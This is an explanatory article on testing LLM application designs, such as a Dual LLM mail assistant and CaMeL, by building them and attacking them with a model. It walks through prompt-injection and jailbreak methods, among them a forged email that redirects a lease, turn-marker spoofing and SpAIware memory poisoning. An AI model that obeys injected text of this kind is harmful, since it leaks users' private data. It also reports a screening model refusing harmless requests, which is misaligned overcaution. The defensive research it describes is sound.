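# Testing the Security of an LLM Application Design by Building It and Attacking It with a Language Model

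## Testing a design by building it and attacking it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that responds to text with more text. An LLM application is software that combines one or more of these models with ordinary code, such as a customer-service chat or a coding tool that edits and runs files. People who propose such applications often claim that the way the parts are arranged makes the application hard to attack, for example because one model approves or blocks another's actions before they happen. One way to test this claim is to build a working version of the application and have another language model attack it. The method descends from the break-in tests of early time-sharing computers. Most of the difficulty is in the last step, judging the design from what happened to one working version of it.

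### Why text can act as an instruction

Most software keeps instructions separate from data. A program that prints letters does not change its behaviour because of a sentence in one of them. Programmers have caused problems by letting the two mix. The classic example is SQL injection, in which a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command and the visitor types something that the database executes.

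The developer's instructions, the user's request and any web page the application has fetched reach a language model as one sequence of text, and nothing outside that text determines which parts the model will act on. Schulhoff (2024), in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, traces the problem to the inability of current architectures to tell a developer's original instructions from other input.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. It is indirect when the text arrives in material the model reads, such as a web page or an incoming message, so the attacker needs no access to the application. A jailbreak is a user's request that gets a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. Simon Willison, who coined "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, complained in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking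 are not the same thing* (2024) that people kept using the term for jailbreaks. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes his definition, in which prompt injection involves joining trusted and untrusted text, whereas a jailbreak attacks the safety filters inside the model. However, the security vendor Pillar Security notes in *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* that two widely used catalogues of attacks, OWASP's list for LLM applications and MITRE ATLAS, classify jailbreaking under prompt injection.

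The distinction between jailbreaks and indirect injections matters for testing because the user is the adversary in a jailbreak but the victim in an indirect injection. In an indirect injection, the harmful act may also be one that nobody would train a model to refuse. For example, mail programs routinely forward files, but forwarding one is harmful here because a stranger asked for it.

Developers try to separate the parts of the input, usually with tags that give each part a role (developer, user, tool), and they train models to respect the tags. The tags help but don't fully solve the problem. Willison describes experiments in which models judged who was speaking partly by the style of the text, which the experimenters call "role confusion". When they reworded attack text so that it looked less like what a model expects inside a given role tag, the average attack success rate fell from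 61% to 10%, although both versions would have meant the same to a human reader.

### A mail assistant

The example from here on is an invented mail assistant with four parts. The planner is a language model that sees only the user's request and turns it into a list of steps. The reader is a language model that sees incoming mail and answers questions about it; it has no tools, so it cannot send, delete or open anything. The checker is a language model that approves or blocks each proposed action. The fourth part is ordinary code, which fetches the messages, passes text between the other parts and performs the actions the checker approves.

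Suppose the user asks the assistant to check the landlord's last message for the date the signed lease is due, and to send the lease to an office address the user types in. The planner writes the steps. The code fetches the landlord's message and passes it to the reader with a question about the date, which the reader answers. The code then assembles the outgoing mail, the checker approves it, and the code sends it.

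The forbidden outcome, which the design exists to prevent, is a private document reaching an address the user did not name. An attacker who can only send the user mail would try to plant text in a message that gets the lease, or last year's tax return, sent somewhere else. The planner never sees that text, and the reader sees it but cannot act on it. However, the reader's answers are passed on, and the checker is a language model that might approve something it should block. A test has to find out whether the attacker can exploit either of these.

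### Red teaming and its neighbours

The general name for this kind of work is red teaming. The colour comes from early nineteenth-century Prussian war games, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) provisionally define AI red teaming as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities, typically in a controlled environment and with the developer's cooperation. They think current practice is too narrow because it concentrates on single models, when the trouble often comes from interactions among models, users and other software, and because it starts only once there is a finished product. Building a trial version of a proposed application and attacking all of it partly addresses both complaints. It does not address the questions they think a red team should ask first, such as whether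 the problem needs AI at all.

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a live system, with its real servers, passwords and staff. It can find an unpatched machine or a careless administrator, which matter a great deal to the owner but reveal almost nothing about the application's design. Testers also can't run one until the system exists.

A fixed benchmark uses the same attack prompts on every target. It takes little effort to run and allows comparisons between systems, but the people who wrote its prompts did not know the design being tested. The mail assistant might withstand a thousand well-known injections only because none of them targeted a reader whose answers pass to a checker.

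In a design review, people read the plan and look for problems. Majumdar and colleagues suggest questions for this stage, such as how components might interact in unexpected ways and how someone could corrupt or intercept the data that flows between them. A reviewer may notice that the reader's answer reaches the checker unaltered, but someone has to run a particular model as the checker to find out how often it will follow an instruction in that answer.

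A formal proof gives the strongest assurance where one is possible, because it shows that, under stated assumptions, the forbidden outcome cannot occur. Such proofs suit structural guarantees, which are properties that ordinary code enforces whatever the models output. No comparable proof is available for how a large language model behaves on arbitrary text, so designs that depend on a model's judgement have to rely on tests.

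### The procedure

The test has six steps.

1. State the claim. "Resists attack" is too vague to test. The claim needs a forbidden outcome that someone can check and a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can change and can spend. Even the short formula for the mail assistant leaves things to settle. If the attacker obtains one paragraph of the lease, pasted into the body of a message, has the document reached him? If the user writes "reply to Maria", has the user named an address?

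2. Build the design. The result is the test build: an actual language model in each role, connected as the plan prescribes, with real or imitation tools. The mail assistant could have a mailbox full of invented messages and an outgoing server that only records what it would have sent.

3. Give an attacker model a goal and limits. The goal is to bring about the forbidden outcome. The limits follow from the threat model. Here the attacker may compose incoming mail and may not touch the user's request or the code, and it has a set number of attempts or a set budget.

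4. Let it search. Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, describe the loop that many automated attackers share. A model writes an attack and submits it to the target, an evaluator rates the exchange, and the attacker revises the attack in the light of the rating and tries again. One complete run from a fresh start, however many attempts it contains, is a campaign.

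5. Judge the results. The judge may be a program, a model or a person. For the mail assistant much of the work is mechanical, since a program can compare the record of outgoing mail with the addresses in the user's request.

6. Draw a conclusion about the design. A success has to be traced to its cause before it counts against the plan, and a failure may only mean that the attacker was weak or gave up early.

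These steps involve three things that people often confuse. The design is a plan that specifies the application's models and programs, what each may see and do, and what passes between them. The test build is one working version of that plan. The deployed system is what users eventually get.

A single design can be built in many ways, some more faithful than others. Suppose the programmer who builds the mail assistant copies the full text of incoming messages into the planner's input, perhaps for debugging, and forgets to remove it. An attack that exploits this reveals a flaw in the build rather than the design, because the design doesn't let the planner see mail. If the attack instead works through the reader's answers, which the design does send onward, the flaw may be in the design. Other faithful builds would then probably share it, though the attack might succeed less often with a better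 model as the checker.

The deployed system can come to differ from both. The company may switch to a newer underlying model, connect a calendar, or let the assistant remember past conversations. Each change may open a route the test build lacked or close one it had.

### From tiger teams to Multics

People began breaking into computers to test their security in the 1960s, when time-sharing systems first let many people use one machine over communication lines. Participants at a security conference in June 1965 asked for studies of how to break the protection of such systems. Government and industry then began to sponsor groups of experts to attempt break-ins. These groups took the name "tiger team" from aerospace engineering, where a 1964 paper had used it for specialists who hunt down every possible source of failure in a spacecraft. By most accounts, the early teams got into every system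 they tried.

The best-documented case is Multics, a time-sharing system that Honeywell sold and that was designed with security as a goal from the start. The US Air Force wanted to serve users with different security clearances on one machine. Karger and Schell (2002) recall in *Thirty Years Later* that the Air Force proposed a project to improve the system's security, but Honeywell at first declined because it considered Multics secure enough already. The Air Force attacked the system to get evidence that it wasn't.

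The original report, Karger and Schell (1974), *Multics Security Evaluation*, describes a small effort that took less than half of one person's working time. The team aimed to find one weakness in each of three areas: hardware, software and operating procedures. They would guess at a weakness, confirm it, develop the attack on a Multics machine at the Rome Air Development Center and then carry it out on another at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), while trying to avoid being noticed by the staff there. They found weaknesses in all three areas. Even then, part of the search was automated, by a program called the subverter that spent 1,100 operating hours attempting operations that the hardware should have refused. It was written to detect random hardware failures and recorded no significant failure of the security hardware, but experiments with it exposed a sequence of instructions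 that bypassed the access checks.

The report is a forerunner of the method described here because Karger and Schell assigned blame carefully. The hardware flaw came from a modification that engineers had made to machines already in service, which the report attributes to carelessness. A software flaw lay in the routine that checked the memory addresses user programs passed to the privileged core of the system. An attacker could supply an address that pointed to a permitted place when the routine checked it and to a forbidden one when the core used it. Karger and Schell thought the idea of such a routine was sound but its execution was hasty. In another case, the developers had moved a privileged routine out of the protected core to make it run faster, although the original design ruled that out. Karger and Schell concluded that Multics was not secure as it stood but was a good base for building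 a secure system.

Design and execution were not as separate as this suggests. According to Multicians, a website on the system's history, an exploit of the argument-handling code led Mike Schroeder and Jerry Saltzer to propose that the hardware check such arguments automatically, and Honeywell built the change into its next machine. A mistake in execution can thus be a reason to change the design, if the design puts a delicate task where mistakes are likely.

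Karger and Schell also wrote that a tiger team like theirs can show that vulnerabilities exist but cannot prove that there are none. For assurance they looked to a "reference monitor", a mechanism that stands between every program and all data. It had to be tamper-proof, check every access, and be small enough for someone to prove it correct. The checker in the mail assistant occupies much the same position. Code can make sure that every action goes through it, but it is hard to see how a language model could be small enough to prove correct. It is also doubtful that the checker is tamper-proof when it reads text that an attacker has influenced.

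### A screening model and its readers

The same questions arise with language models. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users had found many ways to jailbreak it. In December 2022, Armstrong and Gorman (2022) proposed in *Using GPT-Eliezer against ChatGPT Jailbreaking* that a separate model should screen every prompt before it reached ChatGPT. If this evaluator rejected a prompt, the user would get an error message instead of a response. For the trial, they used ChatGPT as the evaluator, told it to answer as Eliezer Yudkowsky (a writer known for his alarm about AI) and warned it that hackers had written some of the prompts.

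The evaluator rejected seven of the nine prompts shown in the post, including requests for illegal help disguised as a poem or a story, and passed two that the authors considered harmless. The two authors reported on the blog of their company, Aligned AI, that the method had eliminated jailbreaking in their tests so far. They also admitted that they had not tested it thoroughly, invited readers to try, and estimated a 95% chance that someone would break the exact approach within a week.

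Readers responded with attacks. Beth Barnes, a safety researcher, got the evaluator to approve a suspicious request by adding text that imitated the end of the prompt and the evaluator's own favourable answer. Gorman replied that the approval had been correct, because ChatGPT produced nothing dangerous when given the same prompt. Barnes acknowledged that she had not been thinking about ChatGPT's half of the pipeline. She then posted a prompt that passed the evaluator and also produced harmful text, though from what she labelled "raw gpt" and not from ChatGPT. Another reader objected that the attack produced only an arbitrary harmful passage, not an answer to a chosen question. Barnes then posted a version to answer a chosen question, with an extract from the output. Nobody had defined the forbidden outcome in advance, and during the exchange it changed from a wrong approval to any harmful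 output, and then to harmful output on request.

Readers also disagreed about what they were attacking. In a footnote, Armstrong and Gorman had advised anyone implementing the idea to first make sure that the user's text could not be confused with the evaluator's instructions. The template they published took no such precaution. When one reader got an attack past the template, another pointed to the footnote and reran the attack with a symbol marking every line of the user's text. The evaluator rejected it. The first reader soon found another prompt that the evaluator approved, though Gorman doubted that the prompt was unsafe. Whether the first attack counts against the proposal depends on whether the proposal is the template alone or includes the footnote.

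Some of the most informative results came from harmless requests. A reader submitted four, including one for the story of Beowulf as a television theme song, and the evaluator refused them all. A filter that blocks nearly everything will score well on a test that counts only successful attacks. The refusals were at least partly due to how the evaluator was built. A reader who removed the Yudkowsky persona and the demand for an explanation found that the evaluator still stopped every malicious example he tried and let his harmless ones through.

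One reader used ChatGPT as a crude attacker, asking it to word a request for birthday-party ideas so that the evaluator would accept it as safe. The evaluator accepted that request, but the same approach failed with a request for help stealing a car.

Vladimir Nesov made the most far-reaching criticism, which was of the plan itself. He pointed out that the evaluator received its instructions and the suspect text through one channel, compared this to the conditions for SQL injection, and recommended several channels with specialised roles. The defence against jailbreaks was exposed to prompt injection because it joined trusted instructions to text from a possible attacker. Armstrong agreed that the two should be kept apart and suggested retraining the model to do this or, for now, enclosing the user's text between random strings of characters. Barnes thought separation was the right aim but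 doubted it would hold, since ChatGPT had presumably had training of that kind and people could still break it. The mail assistant instead attempts the separation with two models, giving the user's request to one and the incoming mail to the other.

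## Applications built from several models, and what their designs promise

Most designs that claim to guarantee some resistance to prompt injection follow the advice Nesov gave in 2022, to keep trusted instructions and suspect text in separate channels. They differ in which part reads the untrusted text and in what that part can affect afterwards. Each design guarantees some properties through its structure, but its other properties hold only while a model behaves well. A tester needs to know which are which, because attacking a structural guarantee involves looking for a bug in the code or a false assumption behind it, while attacking a model's judgement involves looking for text that misleads the model.

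### Filters, and filters on top of filters

The simplest addition to an application is a filter, which is a second model or a smaller classifier that reads text and passes or blocks it. An input filter checks text before it reaches the main model, as Armstrong and Gorman's evaluator did. An output filter checks the main model's answer or, like the checker in the mail assistant, the action the main model proposes. Code can guarantee that nothing bypasses the filter, but whether the filter gives the right verdict depends on a model.

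Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, call filters heuristic. A filter makes attacks harder because the attacker must deceive two models, but it cannot rule out an attack. In one of their examples, a furniture shop's chatbot has a classifier that rejects questions on other topics. The classifier gives a single verdict on the whole message, so a user who combines a question about sofas with a forbidden request may get both through. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, add that detectors often do well on fixed benchmarks but fail against adaptive attacks.

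A natural response is to add another filter. Suppose each of two filters misses 10% of attacks. The share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks, and an attack must pass both to get through. If their mistakes are independent, the second filter misses 10% of the attacks that the first missed, and 1% of all attacks get through. If they miss the same attacks, 10% get through, as many as with one filter. Testing each filter separately gives the two 10% rates but not how often the second filter misses attacks that the first missed.

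Multiplying the filters' miss rates greatly underestimates how many attacks get past both if the filters share even a modest blind spot. Suppose each filter misses 10% of attacks overall. If 8% of attacks use a disguise that neither filter recognises, and each filter independently misses about 2.2% of the rest, about 8% of all attacks get past both. That is eight times the 1% expected if the filters were fully independent. A shared blind spot is likely when both filters run on the same underlying model, or on models trained on similar examples. A second checker in the mail assistant, made from the same model with a reworded prompt, would therefore probably add much less protection than the multiplication suggests.

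The percentages also apply to a particular set of attacks, and an attacker doesn't have to choose from it at random. He can drop attacks that fail and keep looking for one that both filters miss. Two filters can also block more harmless requests than one. If each blocks 5% of them, the pair blocks between 5% and 10%, so unlike with missed attacks, it is better if the filters make the same mistakes.

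### Fixing the plan before reading anything

The main model can still act on any malicious text that gets past a filter. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues collect designs that allow for a worse case, in which any model that reads untrusted text may end up under the attacker's control. Their rule is that once an agent (a model that can call tools) has read such text, the text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The strictest of these designs uses the model only to pick from a fixed list of actions and never shows it the results. That suits a help desk that points customers to the right settings page, but not an assistant that has to read mail.

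Plan-then-execute is a looser design, in which the planner sees the user's request and writes a fixed list of tool calls before the application fetches anything. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a request to send today's schedule to the user's boss, John Doe. The plan has two calls, one to read the calendar and one to send an email to John Doe's address. An attacker who can put an entry in the calendar cannot add a call or change the address, because the planner fixed both before any model read the entry, but the attacker can still dictate what the email says.

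This property is a form of control-flow integrity, which in systems security means that a program can only follow paths set in advance. The application's structure guarantees this only if code carries out the plan. If a language model has the plan in its prompt and calls the tools itself, the plan is an instruction that the model might disregard.

Even when code enforces the plan, it guarantees only which actions are taken and in what order, not their details. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to two ordinary commands, one to find files and one to move them. Injected text could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. In their mail example, the user asks the assistant to answer a message using information from recent mail. The plan includes both searching and replying, so an instruction hidden in the message can widen the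 search and hide the results in the reply as non-printing characters. The pattern also does not help when the user has unknowingly pasted hostile text into the request.

### One reader for each document

Some requests, such as finding this month's invoices and sending them to the accounting department, require a model to read many documents, any of which may be hostile. In the map-reduce design, a separate model reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no to whether the document is an invoice. Ordinary code then combines the answers, or a model with tools can do so if code has first checked that every answer has the required form.

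A hostile file can make its reader answer yes, which gets the file sent to the accountants. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the attacker could have achieved the same by supplying a real invoice. The file cannot change the verdict on any other file, since no other reader sees it. This isolation comes from the design, but the accuracy of each verdict depends on the model. The isolation ends if the combining model reads the selected files, or even their names where the attacker can choose those, so the code has to attach the files without showing them to that model.

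### The Dual LLM pattern and the mail assistant

Map-reduce is a special case of a design that *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed to let an assistant handle mail from strangers. A privileged model receives the user's request, makes the plan and can call tools. A quarantined model processes untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary code stores each free-text answer from the quarantined model under a name, and the privileged model uses the name without receiving the text. The privileged model may receive an answer directly only if code can check it, such as a choice from a fixed set of categories.

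The mail assistant follows this pattern with its planner, its reader and its code, and adds a checker. Change the earlier request slightly, so that the user no longer types the office address but asks the assistant to send the lease to the address in the landlord's last message. The planner might write:

```
message = last_message_from("landlord")
ADDRESS = reader("Which office address does this message give?", message)
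send_mail(to=ADDRESS, attachment="lease.pdf")
```

The code fetches the message, gives it to the reader, stores the reader's answer as ADDRESS and fills it in when sending.

The attacker could send an email under the landlord's name that the search picks up as the latest message. If the email tells the assistant to send last year's tax return as well, the instruction has no effect, because the only model that reads it has no tools and the plan has no step for the tax return. But the email can also give the attacker's address as the office's. The reader then copies out the address, the code fills it in, and the lease goes to the attacker without any change to the plan. This can happen even if the reader works correctly, because the plan asked for an address and the message contained one.

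An attacker controls more of a plan when more of its values come from untrusted text. In one of Willison's later examples, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and the assistant uses the meeting record to determine which document to send. Similarly, if the user of the mail assistant asked it to send the landlord whatever he needs, an attacker could forge a message that makes it send the tax return.

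The checker might stop the email to the attacker because the address is unfamiliar, but it is only a filter. The reader can also do damage without tools. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that its draft reply can include any private data it has been given, and the plan may then send that reply.

### Limiting the form of the answers

One remedy is to restrict what the quarantined model can return. In Jacob and colleagues' version, called type-directed privilege separation, it may return only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list that the developer has vetted. They enforce this with a feature, offered by most model providers, that forces output into a given format. They also cap the length of any list it returns, because a long enough list of numbers could encode text.

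The planner may read these answers and use them to choose its next action, which Willison's exception for checkable answers also permits. In one of three case studies, an agent that repairs software learns the file, line and type of a reported bug without seeing the report. In another, a shopping agent receives two scores for each customer review, which rate how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. Jacob and colleagues report that attempts to give the agent a new task had a success rate of zero in all three studies. Their threat model excludes misleading information, so a fake review that gets a bad product a score of ten out of ten does not count as an attack.

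In the mail assistant, a due date can be written as three whole numbers. An address is free text, but the developer could have the reader choose one from the user's address book. At worst, the attacker could then get the lease sent to the wrong acquaintance. The assistant also could not write to any new address it found in a message.

### CaMeL: labels on data and rules in code

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) lets free text through but tracks where it came from. Willison welcomed it as addressing a flaw in his own pattern. The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program, calls the tools and attaches labels to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of label, *Sources* for where a value came from and *Readers* for who may see it. The interpreter also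 tracks which values were used to make which others. Before each tool call it runs a policy, a short function that inspects the arguments and their labels and allows or refuses the call. One policy lets an agent change a password only if the new password comes from a trusted source.

A policy for the mail assistant could let a private document go only to an address the user supplied or to someone already allowed to read it. If the user types in the office address, its source is the user, and the mail goes out. If the address comes from the reader, its source is a message that anyone might have sent, and the interpreter refuses the call or asks the user to confirm. The message's wording can't change this outcome, because no model takes part in the decision.

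The labels record where an address came from, not whether it is correct, so the interpreter refuses even a genuine message from the landlord. It also blocks only what the policies forbid, and none of them forbids showing the user what a message says, so a forged message could still make the assistant tell the user a false due date.

The guarantee also depends on the interpreter assigning the labels correctly. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) discusses two criticisms by Garby and colleagues. The first is that the interpreter misses some indirect dependencies. For example, a program may change a variable only if an untrusted message contains a certain word. The variable then depends on the message even when the word is absent, but the interpreter may still treat it as trusted. The second is that CaMeL retries programs that fail, and since a refusal may depend on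 private data, the pattern of retries can reveal some of that data. Like the address-checking routine in Multics, the dependency tracking is a sensible idea with a gap in its implementation, and a tester can look for such gaps in any build.

### What CaMeL costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how CaMeL affects task completion on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark for managing industrial equipment in which a coordinating agent delegates tasks to four specialist agents. They ran 112 tasks with five underlying models and used another language model to judge whether the agents had completed each task. When every agent used CaMeL, the share of completed tasks fell by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, it fell by 13.4 points.

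These runs had no policies switched on, so none of the loss came from refused actions. Most of the failures happened because the planner had to write the whole program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can take an extra step when a search returns something unexpected, but a CaMeL program can only follow branches that the planner anticipated. In several cases, a specialist could not find data for the requested machine or period and returned data for a similar one, and the program continued anyway.

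Policies can also make CaMeL refuse harmless tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with policies on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, chat, banking and travel tasks, with no attacks present and Claude Haiku 4.5 as the underlying model. CaMeL completed 49 of the tasks. In 17 cases, both CaMeL and the researchers' own checker blocked the plan. These were false alarms, like the ChatGPT evaluator's refusals of harmless requests. Another 22 tasks failed under both systems because the plan did not do what the user wanted. The comparison has no undefended run, so the 49 completions alone don't show how much CaMeL reduced task completion.

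### Checking a plan before it runs

A CaMeL program may read files and send several mails before a policy stops it. CaMeLoT, the checker that Nikolaou and colleagues built, examines the program before any tool runs. It translates the program into a finite-state machine, which is a map of the points the program can reach and the steps between them. It marks each point with the tool called there and with whether the tool's arguments derive from untrusted data. A model checker, which here means a program that explores every path through such a map, then tests it against rules in temporal logic. A rule for the mail assistant could be

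AG(call_send_mail ⇒ recipient_trusted),

where AG means "in every state on every path". The plan that takes the address from the landlord's message breaks this rule. The model checker returns the offending path, and the planner gets a description of it and a limited number of chances to write a better program.

Temporal logic can also express rules about the order of events, which do not fit naturally into CaMeL's check of one call at a time. For example, a rule can require that a human approve before the agent cuts a computer off from the network, or that someone eventually resolve or escalate every incident the agent opens. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for a security team's workflow and an unsafe plan that breaks each one. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the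 comparison is more an illustration of the method than a measurement of its performance.

Each of these proofs covers one program, so a new request needs a new proof. The proofs rely on CaMeL's assumptions, in particular that the user's request and the output of certain tools are trustworthy, and they cover only what can be determined from the program's text. CaMeLoT fully reproduces 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies for AgentDojo. The other six depend on facts known only at run time, such as who can currently read a shared file, so the interpreter still has to enforce those policies. The translation assumes that a loop may run any number of times, so it may reject a safe program but should not miss a violation. Testers still have to examine the translation code, the run-time rules, and whether a harmful plan could satisfy every rule.

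### Machine-checked verdicts on leaks

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proves stronger results, which cover every way a model might behave. They hold within a stated threat model for agents that run a fixed plan under a monitor, which is code that allows or refuses each tool call.

It is not obvious what should count as a leak. A strict definition, called noninterference, requires that nothing the attacker sees depends on the user's private data. A calendar assistant that tells people when its user is free violates this by doing its job. Dongol instead compares the real agent with a reference agent, which runs the same plan under the same monitor but has a model that never obeys untrusted text. Two runs r₁ and r₂ with different secrets form a leak if

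Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂),

where Act is what the attacker sends and Obs is what the attacker sees. An agent is relatively secure if any two secrets that a leak of the real agent tells apart are also told apart by some leak of the reference agent. The attacker may need a different message to produce the second leak. If an injected instruction makes the calendar assistant reveal the user's free hours, the assistant is still relatively secure, because an honest request for a meeting would have revealed them too.

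Dongol worked out 25 small examples in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that mechanically checks every step of a proof. The Dual LLM examples involve a user's private notes and an email from an attacker. In the basic plan, the quarantined model uses both to draft a reply, and the code sends it to the attacker.

| Version of the plan | Verdict | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No tags on the data | Leaks | The quarantined model can quote the notes in its reply |
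| Tags, and a monitor that refuses to send the attacker anything derived from the notes | Secure, whatever the quarantined model answers | No reply goes out, not even an honest one |
| The same, but the attacker can see refused requests and their contents | Leaks | The refused reply can contain the notes |
| Tags, but the plan sends only "1" or "0", depending on the quarantined model's answer | Leaks | Both values are public, but the choice between them can depend on the notes |

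The tagged plan is secure because it never answers anyone. A monitor that refused every call would pass the same test, so Dongol warns that whether the agent completes its tasks must be checked separately. Visible refusals matter because developers may not think of error messages and logs as output. Revealing only which tool the monitor refused is harmless in the tagged plan, but not in another example, where an injected email makes the agent call an internal tool that a private setting either permits or forbids. Anyone who sees the refusal learns the setting.

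The leak through "1" or "0" occurs because these tags track data as it passes from one value to the next, but not how a decision affects what happens afterwards. CaMeL has a strict mode meant to prevent this, but Dongol leaves that mode for future work.

The same method shows a limit of defences that mark untrusted text and ask the model not to obey it. In the proofs, the attacker chooses how the model reacts to what it reads. If the marking keeps different texts distinct, the attacker can choose a model that treats the marked text exactly as an unprotected model treats the original, so the design leaks. The design is secure if one assumes that the model does not obey marked text, but a proof about the design cannot establish that assumption, so one has to test the particular model.

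Each assumption behind the favourable verdicts is worth attacking separately. The verdicts assume that trusted code runs the plan, and that every tool call and every reading of untrusted text goes through the monitor. They assume that the attacker cannot see refusals or detect when the user is shown an answer, which is false if the answer loads an image from the attacker's server. They also assume that a new session clears everything the model has retained from untrusted text. The SpAIware attack violated this last assumption. A page that a user asked ChatGPT about made it store an instruction in its long-term memory, and in later conversations ChatGPT followed the instruction and sent the user's messages out inside the web addresses of images.

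The proofs do not cover attacks that make the agent do harm without leaking anything, mistakes by the planner, tools whose replies depend on what the agent asks them, or systems of several agents. Each Dual LLM verdict also applies to only one plan. But a proof that a plan leaks gives a tester a concrete test to run on a build, because it consists of two secrets, one message from the attacker and the difference to look for in the results.

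### Several agents in a chain

A system can be insecure in Dongol's sense even when each of its parts is secure. One example agent is secure if it can only read mail or only fetch web pages, but leaks if it can do both. A similar problem arises when one agent calls another as a tool. The called agent treats the message as its user's request, although the calling agent may have included untrusted text in it.

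Suppose the mail assistant hands sending to a separate dispatch agent, and both use CaMeL. The assistant's planner never receives the landlord's message, but its program may combine a sentence of its own with the reader's summary of that message in the request to the dispatch agent. The dispatch agent's planner treats the whole request as trusted and may turn an instruction in the summary into an extra step of its program. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, and they carried out such an attack on a system of three agents that each used CaMeL.

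They also prove that the problem is general for agents arranged in a tree, where each agent except the top one receives instructions from exactly one other agent. The proof assumes that some request can make an agent pass one tool's result to another tool or agent. Suppose an agent has a tool that returns untrusted data. If the agent has a subordinate, it can put the data into the subordinate's instructions. If it has a superior, it can return the data to the superior, which can include them in its next instructions to the same agent. In both cases, untrusted text reaches a planner as a request, so control-flow integrity fails for the whole system even if each agent has it individually.

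Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every message between agents into two parts. The first is an instruction, which the interpreter must prevent from depending on any tool's output. The second is a set of labelled values that the receiving agent's program can use but its planner cannot read. The agents' plans then combine into one overall plan that depends only on trusted text. Untrusted data can still determine which of the plan's existing branches runs, which is how the plan that sent "1" or "0" leaked.

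The argument assumes that the agents are arranged in a tree and that the interpreter recognises every value derived from a tool. Multi-CaMeL extends CaMeL's interpreter, which misses some dependencies, so the existing implementation may sometimes let untrusted data shape an instruction. The argument does not cover agents that share a memory, write to each other as equals or call each other in a loop.

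On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL's task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than that of agents with ordinary CaMeL, and 0.85 points lower with the two strongest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran injection attacks on a version of AgentDojo they had adapted to several agents. Averaged over the five models, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded against unprotected agents, 0.2% against agents with ordinary CaMeL and none against multi-CaMeL. Because these attacks came from a fixed benchmark, and GPT-5.5 withstood all of them without protection, the argument about what can reach each planner is better evidence for multi-CaMeL than the absence of successful attacks.

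## Building a test version that resembles the real system

An attacker model needs a running application to attack, so the tester has to build one from the plan. Shortcuts in building it can change which attacks succeed, which matters because the tester wants to learn about the real system. That is the system users get or, if nobody has built it yet, the one its proposers intend to deploy.

### Four possible outcomes

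Any given attack may or may not work on each of the two systems.

| | Works on the real system | Fails on the real system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Works on the test build | Weakness found | False alarm |
| Fails on the test build | Weakness missed | Both systems resist this attack |

A false alarm wastes the developers' time and might lead them to reject a good design. A missed weakness is usually worse, because the testers see only a failed attack and can't tell whether the real system would also resist it.

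Suppose an attacker model tries 1,000 attacks on the test build and 50 succeed. The testers repeat those 50 on the real system, where 30 work, so 20 were false alarms. Suppose 19 of the 950 failed attacks would also have worked on the real system. To find any of these, the testers would have to repeat some of the failed attacks too, and a random sample of 100 would still have about a one-in-eight chance of including none of the 19.

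Even that would not reveal attacks the attacker never wrote. An attacker that learns from the test build's responses refines ideas that work there and drops ideas that might have worked only on the real system.

### What the test build has to copy

Each model in the real system has a prompt from the developer, often a long one revised after earlier mishaps. A tester working from a diagram will probably write only a few lines. The short prompt tends to create weaknesses that the real system lacks, because it leaves out the long one's warnings. It can also hide weaknesses, since a real prompt may tell the model to do something an attacker can exploit, such as following the instructions on any form a customer sends. If the real prompts exist, the tester should copy them word for word.

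The code between the models joins text from different sources, and small details of how it does this can affect which attacks work. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest to attack a simulated mail assistant. The top-ranked teams often typed the special markers that tell a model where a user's turn begins, so that the model would mistake part of an email for a new request. In the second round, the organisers stripped these markers from the input. If the real system strips them and the test version doesn't, the tester will find attacks that fail on the real system. A hastily written test version also lacks features, which hides any weaknesses in them. CaMeL's retries and the visible refusals in Dongol's examples could both reveal private data, but a quick test build might have neither retries nor error messages.

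Leaving out a tool hides the weaknesses an attacker could exploit through it. An imitation tool that is more lenient than the original, for example by accepting a badly formed address, adds weaknesses that the real system doesn't have. The choice of tools and tasks can greatly affect the results. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, planted an undisguised instruction in each of AgentDojo's four environments, with a small open model as the agent. The instruction worked about 25% of the time in the team-chat environment and about 20% in the banking one, but almost never in the office and travel ones.

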